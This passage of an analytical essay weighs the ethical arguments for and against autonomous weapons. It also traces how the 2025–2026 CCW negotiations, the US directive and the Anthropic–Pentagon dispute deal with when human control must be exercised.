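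Neither question mentioned what the army would do instead. The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that this mattered, and in 2016 he published two experiments in which groups of Americans read different descriptions. People were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. Later, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied how often the weapons made mistakes compared with weapons under human control. Attitudes depended heavily on the error rate, and the researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

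These experiments are a problem for Sparrow's argument. If people dislike the weapons mainly because they expect them to hit the wrong targets, their dislike rests on a prediction that good test results could change, rather than on a shared understanding that killing by robot is contemptuous. Skerker and colleagues also doubt that opinion data can show a weapon to be evil in itself. They point out that the weapons people usually consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do.

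The phrase "without human intervention" covers both the river munition and the headquarters software. A respondent who answered "opposed" may have pictured a machine that decides for itself which war to fight, and might not object to a munition that can attack only tanks, in one strip, for forty minutes. A survey cannot establish what the public thinks of such limits unless it describes them.

### Acting for the right reasons

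Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would survive any technical progress. They published two in 2015. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), one of them is about moral judgement:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. They can't. As the philosopher John McDowell argued, however subtle the rules are, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong.
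3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise is less plausible now than when it was proposed. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that programmers can let a machine infer its own principles from a large set of examples, and engineers now build most AI systems this way. Whether such a system has moral judgement is debatable, but programmers can build it without writing the rules down first.

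Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that always chose correctly:

1. Whoever kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. So an autonomous weapon never kills for the right reasons, even when it kills the right people.

Most of us would rather an army did not recruit a soldier who enlists because they enjoy killing, even if that soldier obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets. We would be more troubled if the army recruited thousands of such soldiers as a matter of policy. Purves and colleagues think an army of autonomous weapons would be troubling in a similar way. They regard this as a strong reason against such weapons, though large enough benefits could outweigh it.

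Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the argument, note that it can also favour autonomous weapons. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, unlike a soldier who enjoys killing. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives favours the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Only an idealised army would be better than the weapon in this respect. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the argument is unsound.

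The more common reply is that harm to civilians matters more than the killer's state of mind. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is its best-known defender. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin asks only that a robot behave better than the average soldier, and he cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War to show how low that standard is. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 150 more wrong targets than the machine. It would be hard to convince the victims' families that the soldier's moral judgement justified those additional mistakes.

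Häyry makes the same point from the victim's side, by comparing a civilian in the path of a shell with one approached by an armed drone. A responsible human fired the shell, and it will explode when it arrives. The drone is beyond human control, but it checks its target once more, correctly identifies a civilian and flies away. Almost anyone in the civilian's position would prefer the drone.

Sparrow answers that Arkin has chosen the wrong standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. We may expect every soldier to commit no such killings, even though few armies manage it. Sparrow is also not persuaded if civilians say they would prefer the robots, since they are choosing between two threats that the attacker has imposed on them.

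This answer works well for someone judging a soldier, but poorly for someone equipping an army. A minister choosing between two forces that will both make mistakes is answerable for the extra deaths if they pick the worse one. The argument from outcomes is therefore strong where the only choice is between the machine and the soldier. It is weaker where an operator could approve each strike, because the army could then have both the machine's accuracy and a person's reasons. The defence of autonomous weapons also need not rest on outcomes alone. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends them using the same just war theory that many opponents rely on.

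How far early limits meet the objection depends on who the killer is. Nobody objects that a shell has no reasons, because the gunners have them. The commander who launches the river munition can likewise act for a good reason, such as stopping an armoured attack. But the munition still chooses between one vehicle and another, and nobody has a reason for that choice. The choice hardly matters morally if tanks are the only vehicles in the strip, but it matters a great deal on a road with ambulances and buses. The objection therefore becomes weaker as people narrow what the weapon can choose between. It applies in full to the headquarters software, which also chooses the battle.

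The objection that autonomous weapons choose whom to kill without having a reason has an awkward consequence for mines. It would apply to a mine that recognised soldiers and let children pass, because that mine would make a choice, but not to an ordinary mine, which makes none. Anyone who accepts the objection has to add that sparing the children matters more, and so accept that outcomes can outweigh it.

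Sparrow argues that recognising a morally difficult case takes the same judgement as resolving it. Designers might have the weapon refer difficult cases to an operator, to bring a person's reasons back into the decision, but if we cannot trust a machine to resolve those cases, we cannot trust it to identify them either. This is an argument for having people decide in advance which situations the weapon may enter.

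### Mercy and refusal

George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at fascists, but he held his fire because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The shot would have been lawful, since the man had not surrendered and was not wounded.

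Heyns's report to the United Nations contains an argument from cases like this:

1. The law of war sets a minimum, and permits some killings that a decent person would hold back from.
2. Human soldiers sometimes do hold back, out of what Heyns calls grace and compassion.
3. A machine that its makers have built to meet the minimum cannot rise above it.
4. So replacing soldiers with machines removes a restraint that the law does not supply.

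Soldiers can also refuse orders, so a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs many of them to agree. The report quotes a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups, and it warns that governments could use robots against their own people.

Häyry replies that pity may lead a soldier to break off an attack, but grief or rage may lead the same soldier to carry out one that a calmer person would not. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the number of war crimes that American troops in the Army's Iraq survey reported committing or witnessing "staggering". Nobody knows whether mercy or rage is more common in war. Atrocities leave bodies that investigators can count, but an act of mercy may leave no evidence. We know that Orwell spared the man with the trousers only because he wrote about it.

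But armies can replace a frightened soldier with a remote pilot instead of an autonomous weapon. The pilot is far from the fighting but can still feel pity. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that a soldier's virtues still matter in a war fought with machines. If so, the rage of soldiers under fire is a reason to move people away from the fighting, but not to remove them from the decision to use force.

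Early limits do not restore mercy of Orwell's kind, which needs someone who can see the victim, because there is no victim to see when the commander launches the munition. The commander can be humane in a general way, by excluding the road to a field hospital or by not launching at all, but cannot spare one person because of how they look at the moment of attack. This objection therefore applies almost as fully to the bounded munition as to the headquarters software, and it also applies to mines and to artillery when no observer is watching the target. Armies have used artillery this way for more than a century, so the lack of mercy counts against a weapon but is probably not enough to condemn it.

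Refusal is different, because an officer can refuse to launch, whereas with the headquarters software there is no launch order to refuse. But early control leaves fewer people who can refuse. Shelling a town with a hundred gun crews takes the cooperation of several hundred people, while one obedient officer may be able to launch a hundred munitions.

### People as data, and the ICRC's line

A target profile for soldiers on foot might combine body heat, height, a way of moving and an object shaped like a rifle. Opponents call what follows digital dehumanisation, and their argument runs roughly like this:

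1. An autonomous weapon can target a person only as a pattern of sensor readings.
2. The pattern leaves out everything that makes it a serious matter to kill someone.
3. To kill a person because of such a pattern is to treat them as an object.
4. It is wrong to treat people as objects, even in war.

Human Rights Watch writes that because these machines are not alive, they would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. Heyns's report mentions the fear that the weapons will become a kind of mechanised pesticide, and people "vermin" to be exterminated.

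The obvious reply is that soldiers also shoot at patterns. A helicopter gunner with a thermal sight sees a pale shape, and a sniper may know nothing about the target except the uniform. The law also allows attacks on people because of the category they belong to. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel's idea of respect was mainly about the victim. We respect people when we attack them for something they chose to do, such as taking up arms, and not for their ethnicity or where they happen to be. A weapon that attacks only people carrying arms meets this standard better than a shell that kills everyone at a crossroads.

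The strength of this reply depends on the profile, and whoever writes the profile can include anything a sensor can measure, even traits the victims did not choose, such as looking like a man of fighting age. Also, even when a soldier and software start from the same pale shape, the soldier can notice something the category leaves out, as Orwell did, while the software can detect only what its makers trained it to detect. But a gunner who fires over a hill doesn't notice such things either, so this argument again applies to more than autonomous weapons.

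In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and strictly limit those aimed at objects. It argued on ethical grounds that delegating the use of force to machines weakens human agency, spreads moral responsibility too thinly and offends human dignity, and that these problems are most acute when the targets are people. The 1997 mine treaty is a precedent, since it bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, though it is less clear that states adopted it for the same reasons. Heyns wrote that states banned landmines partly because machines should not have power over life and death, whereas Häyry traces the ban to the ordinary requirements to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm.

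The ICRC's line depends on what the weapon is designed to detect, not on who dies. This seems arbitrary if the wrong lies in killing without deliberation. The munition with the armour profile may kill three people in a fighting vehicle, or ten if it is carrying troops, and no human will have thought about any of them individually.

There are better reasons for drawing the line there. A tank's crew can stop matching the target profile by leaving the tank, though not in the 12.5 seconds of a dive, whereas a person targeted by their bodily features has no equivalent way out. The tank's profile also describes a machine built for war, so nobody has to specify which features make a human being killable. Military machines are also easier to identify correctly. Sparrow accepts that software can already tell tanks and warships from civilian vehicles and vessels in some settings, but expects it to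 have much more trouble telling a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush.

Limits on area and time make no difference to this objection. If the infantry profile is wrong, it is as wrong over an empty field for fifteen minutes as over a town for nine hours. The armour profile falls outside the ICRC's ban in both places, though it would still have to satisfy the limits on weapons aimed at objects. Nobody can promise that the headquarters software will not target people, because it can add them to its own target list.

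### Finland's ethical test

In 2019, Finland's ethical condition was that human control must be sufficient to preserve human agency and moral responsibility, two of the ICRC's three concerns. The condition omitted the third, dignity, which most directly supports a ban on targeting people.

Finland wanted people to be responsible for *decisions to use force*, but did not ask that a person decide on each death. This is close to the more lenient reading of Heyns's argument. The commander who sends the armour munition over a strip they know, for a period in which they can foresee what might happen there, exercises agency and can bear the moral responsibility. In the case of the headquarters software, nobody decided to use force at the crossing, so nobody exercised agency or can bear the moral responsibility.

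Finland and the ICRC disagree about the infantry munition. If its limits are tight, it can meet Finland's test as well as the armour munition does. Objecting to it then requires the belief that killing by target profile wrongs the victim even when someone is fully responsible for it. The dignity and data arguments are the main support for that belief, and both are hard to reconcile with the view that artillery is acceptable. Finland's test rests on less disputed premises, but it gives soldiers on foot no protection beyond what a careful commander gives them.

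The test depends on the word "sufficient", which Finland did not define, and mines show why it needs a definition. A soldier who buries a mine decides to use force and is responsible for that decision at the time. If a farmer steps on the mine four years later, after the war has ended, it is much less plausible that the soldier decided on this use of force. Finland has had reason to consider this example, since it left the mine-ban treaty in January 2026 with Russia in mind. At some point between forty minutes and four years, what the weapon does stops being something a person decided, and Finland has not said where that point is.

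## How the draft international rules place human control in time

The draft international rules also don't specify when in the operating sequence human control must be possible. They set conditions for particular steps, and people can meet nearly all of those conditions before launch. The river munition with the armour profile would probably comply with the drafts even with its radio off.

The drafts follow the two-tier approach, a compromise between a complete ban and no new rules. The first tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons if people take certain measures. A complete ban would prohibit missile defences that few governments oppose. Rules without any ban would let a state deploy a weapon it could not direct, as long as it followed the procedures. Keeping both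 tiers was one of Switzerland's three criteria for the GGE's final report, according to a transcript of the group's last session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### The clauses of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on the 18 December 2025 version of the rolling text. The text defines an autonomous weapon only by the last steps of the sequence, from identifying a target to engaging it. Human control before those steps therefore cannot exempt a weapon from the rules, but it can help with compliance.

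The definition may also cover weapons that normally have late control. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding in September 2026 that the definition covers any use of a system with the relevant capability. On that reading, a munition that can dive without approval is still a LAWS even when an operator approves every dive.

The first tier bans using a LAWS if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This is mainly a test of planning, because people have to anticipate effects before the attack. The commander at the river can estimate the risk of a wrongful match, which was 18% in the earlier example. The clause has no threshold, so lawyers would still have to decide whether 18% is acceptable. The headquarters software almost certainly fails this test, because whoever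 switches it on at the start of a war cannot foresee what it will attack in the third month.

But this clause prohibits the software because its attacks are unpredictable, not because no human is involved. If engineers somehow made those attacks foreseeable, the clause would no longer prohibit the software. Finland's proposed ban still would, as long as no human validated the missions the software set itself.

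The measures in the second tier apply to different steps:

| Measure in the December 2025 text | When people have to act | The river munition with its radio off |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | No time stated | Passes if the commander does this before launch |
| People limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Mission planning | Passes |
| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | After activation, but only if the mission changes | Passes, because its limits are fixed |
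| People can deactivate the system in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself | After activation, or in design | Passes, because it destroys itself after forty minutes |
| People confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects | Mission planning | Passes with the armour profile |

The human assessment concerns, in particular, the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander can assess their likely effects without knowing which vehicle the weapon will select, so an assessment before launch seems to be enough.

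The words "and/or" matter most for late control because they allow a timer alone, although a timer cannot respond to a bus that arrives after twenty minutes. If the clause had only "and", somebody would have to be able to stop the munition in flight. The measures are also weaker than the bans, since states "should" use them to ensure human judgement and control. A government could ignore one of them and argue that it had used other means.

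### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus after the United States and Russia insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report keeps a definition, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgement. It no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

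Some of the cuts therefore removed duties from the earliest steps of the sequence. The December text had a clause against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Brazil hoped future work would restore the clause.

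The report kept legal review of weapons, so states still have to check a weapon before anyone uses it. But Finland argued in 2018 that designers must do more when operators can do less, and the text no longer contains design duties that would require this.

The removal of predictability from the draft matters for the same reason. A commander who launches a munition without a link has to rely on a prediction, because nobody can correct the munition after launch. Ukraine argued that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system. The United Kingdom replied that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, but it was willing to keep some of them with qualifications. Australia suggested "adequately" predictable, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate. Such a qualifier would have met the legal objection better than deleting the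 words. In den Bosch's later summary mentions only a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

The rule on changing the mission had been one of the most disputed measures. It survived, because Türkiye recorded its interpretation of it on the last day. The 3 September draft by In den Bosch used "material" to describe the changes that need approval, to avoid the ambiguity of "substantially", but this hardly settles whether five extra minutes over the same road would count.

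Israel wanted to remove the requirement for human approval from this rule and prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL. Under that wording, the river munition could add fuel trucks to its own target profile if they were lawful targets. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system, because the draft allowed any human to authorise a change, including an employee of the manufacturer who knew nothing about the river crossing.

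The limits on target types, duration and area probably survived in some form, as did the deactivation clause, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the cuts. The cap on the number of engagements is less likely to have survived, because In den Bosch removed it from the draft during the session. Denmark welcomed the removal, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the cap back. Norway pointed out that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. For a reusable drone with ten bombs, that authorisation may be the only point after launch at which someone has to reconsider the attack.

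### The argument over "control"

The December text called the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement means applying the law to the facts, and control means making the weapon act on that judgement. "Context-appropriate" allows the kind and timing of control to vary, so a crew defending a ship and a commander launching a munition could exercise control differently.

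Many supporters of the phrase already saw it as a concession. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium recalled that it and others had started from "meaningful human control". Norway argued for keeping human control in the text because people should remain central to the use of force, still have to interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and must be able to make the weapon follow their judgement. Panama added that human control helps establish who is legally responsible when an attack goes wrong.

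In the final session, In den Bosch reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so "human" now describes only the judgment. Pakistan objected that this might lead readers to think a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom supported the new order because it thought human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Greece could accept the change because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

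Israel had opposed the old phrase because, read as a single concept, it suggested ongoing human control of the weapon. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Israel also objected to requiring a human to determine the legality of each specific use. It argued that the text should address the result IHL requires without prescribing how people reach it.

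The United States similarly held that IHL already governs these weapons, so it preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Its position had hardened over the six months to September, according to a diplomat quoted by Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Russia still wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

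These governments reasonably worry that a procedural rule could prohibit a defence system that never breaks the law. But a rule that covered only results would give commanders little guidance before launch, the stage where Israel itself places much of the human role. Commanders learn the result of an attack only after the strike. Before launch, they can check only whether somebody has set the limits, assessed the likely effects and arranged a way to end the mission.

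Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. It also understood the rule on changing the mission to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had already authorised.

Much of this interpretation is less contentious than it sounds. Norway, Denmark, Bulgaria and China also accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary. The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Sri Lanka came closest to the opposite view. It called the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would reduce control to programming before the mission. It wanted real-time control so that people could deactivate the weapon in time.

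Delegates also disagreed, though not along the usual alliances, about whether control must only be possible or must be exercised. The draft required that people *can* limit the weapon's effects. The ICRC thought this was already a minimum, since it required only an ability. The United States considered "can" too weak, because people do not comply with IHL merely by being able to limit civilian harm. It was right about planning, because being able to restrict the search area protects nobody unless someone does so. The American proposals were weaker on control after launch.

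### Whether the commander must still be able to act

Ireland proposed that people should be able to give effect to their legal judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Norway worried that In den Bosch's draft treated a determination before activation as sufficient in every case, although the duty of constant care may require a reassessment later, so it suggested adding cases in which changing circumstances require a new judgement.

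If the bus stops beside the fighting vehicle at 14:20, the Norwegian wording would require somebody to be able to act on the new facts. The river munition with its radio off would not meet this requirement unless its software could recognise the bus and break off the attack as the commander would have wanted. Of all the proposals on timing, this one would have most affected weapons that people can control only early in the operating sequence.

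Singapore objected that it amounted to constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It said that in air defence the threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that people would need to be able to apply a judgement whenever the law required one, not to exercise constant control.

Finland shared Singapore's concern and asked to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate argued that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack. The delegate said an autonomous weapon differs because its onboard intelligence can abort the attack at any point in the authorised operation.

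This is the clearest explanation Finland has given of why it does not insist on late human control, and it is only partly convincing. A munition with no radio may strike forty minutes after its point of no return, compared with about thirty seconds for a shell. The munition's software can make up for the missing operator only if it can detect whatever would have made the operator stop the attack. The munition in the earlier examples checks only whether a vehicle matches its profile, so it would attack the fighting vehicle beside the bus. Finland's argument works better for a munition that also counts bystanders and aborts if their number exceeds a limit the commander set.

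Pakistan was worried that a commander could assess the mission carefully and then have no influence over the weapon. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander could be as careful as possible at 14:00 and still have no capacity to act at 14:20.

According to the United Nations transcript, the United States offered a compromise for long gaps between judgement and effect. Where feasible, states would arrange for people to watch the weapon and to divert it, pause it or call off its attack. This recognises that the length of the gap matters, but "feasible" has the same weakness as the exception in the 2022 joint paper. The compromise would therefore need a further rule on when an army may choose a weapon without a receiver.

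### The states that were ready to negotiate

On 5 September 2025, a year before the final report, 42 states delivered a joint statement to the GGE, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). They called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (*Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*).

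In November 2025 a similar group put the same position in writing in the CCW's *Working paper* (2025). The paper had the support of 42 parties, including Finland, France, Germany and Pakistan, and of two observers, Kiribati and Thailand. The signatories noted "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control, and expected to resolve the remaining differences by the end of the GGE's mandate, or else in the treaty negotiations.

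They were right that the text contained enough to negotiate over, but too hopeful that positions would converge. The extra year brought more supporters but a weaker text. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but opening negotiations requires consensus.

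Austria warned that another mandate only for discussion would not settle any of the questions left open in the GGE's last week. It wanted the agreed elements to become the basis of a negotiating mandate in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what would follow. In October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United Kingdom did not back the call. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules.

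At the conference, a clear majority first supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan became weaker during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

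The final document gives the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia held that existing IHL already governs the technology and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

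The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

Switzerland's argument has some merit, because the GGE previously had to formulate *elements* of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. The difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may matter little if the group produces a good text. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the mandate no longer guarantees that the text will include either. The group could spend two years on a list of good practices for mission planning and still fulfil its mandate.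 Any state that dislikes a stronger text can also block it at the end.

### The American directive

Until states agree on an instrument, each applies its own policy alongside IHL. The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09. The version of 25 January 2023 (cited in Sari 2026) requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target or to keep a live link to the weapon.

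Most of the safeguards apply before a weapon is used. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include some supervised defences against fast or massed attacks. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator.

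The river munition could meet these conditions with its radio off if it stopped when the forty minutes ran out. In practice, the directive is therefore closer to Finland's mission framework than the American position in Geneva might suggest. The important difference is that the Pentagon can revise its own directive, and can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, whereas a treaty would bind it until the United States withdrew. This probably explains part of the American preference for guidelines.

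### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, raised the question of whether a company may also set limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as the main reason for the refusal on weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop, and that proper oversight for such weapons did not exist. He did not object to these weapons in principle, accepting that they might become important for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more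 reliable.

The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions. On this view, the law and the government's own policy already set the limits, and a commander should not have to ask a supplier for permission during an operation. After Anthropic refused to change its position, the Pentagon moved to designate it a risk to the military supply chain, and the company went to court.

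Amodei and the Pentagon may have meant different weapons. Amodei used "fully autonomous" for any weapon that takes humans out of the loop and automates selecting and engaging targets, which would include the river munition with its radio off. The Pentagon could count the commander's setting of the strip, the profile and the forty minutes as human involvement. Both could therefore oppose the headquarters software and still disagree about the munition.

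The Pentagon is right that a private company's restrictions are a poor substitute for public rules. Another supplier may accept the use that Anthropic refuses, and voters cannot remove a company's directors. But Anthropic's objection concerned the reliability of its own product, which its engineers are well placed to judge. The effect of a promise of "all lawful uses" depends on how much the law prohibits. Because the international rules are still unwritten, such a promise would leave the limits on timing mostly to a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.
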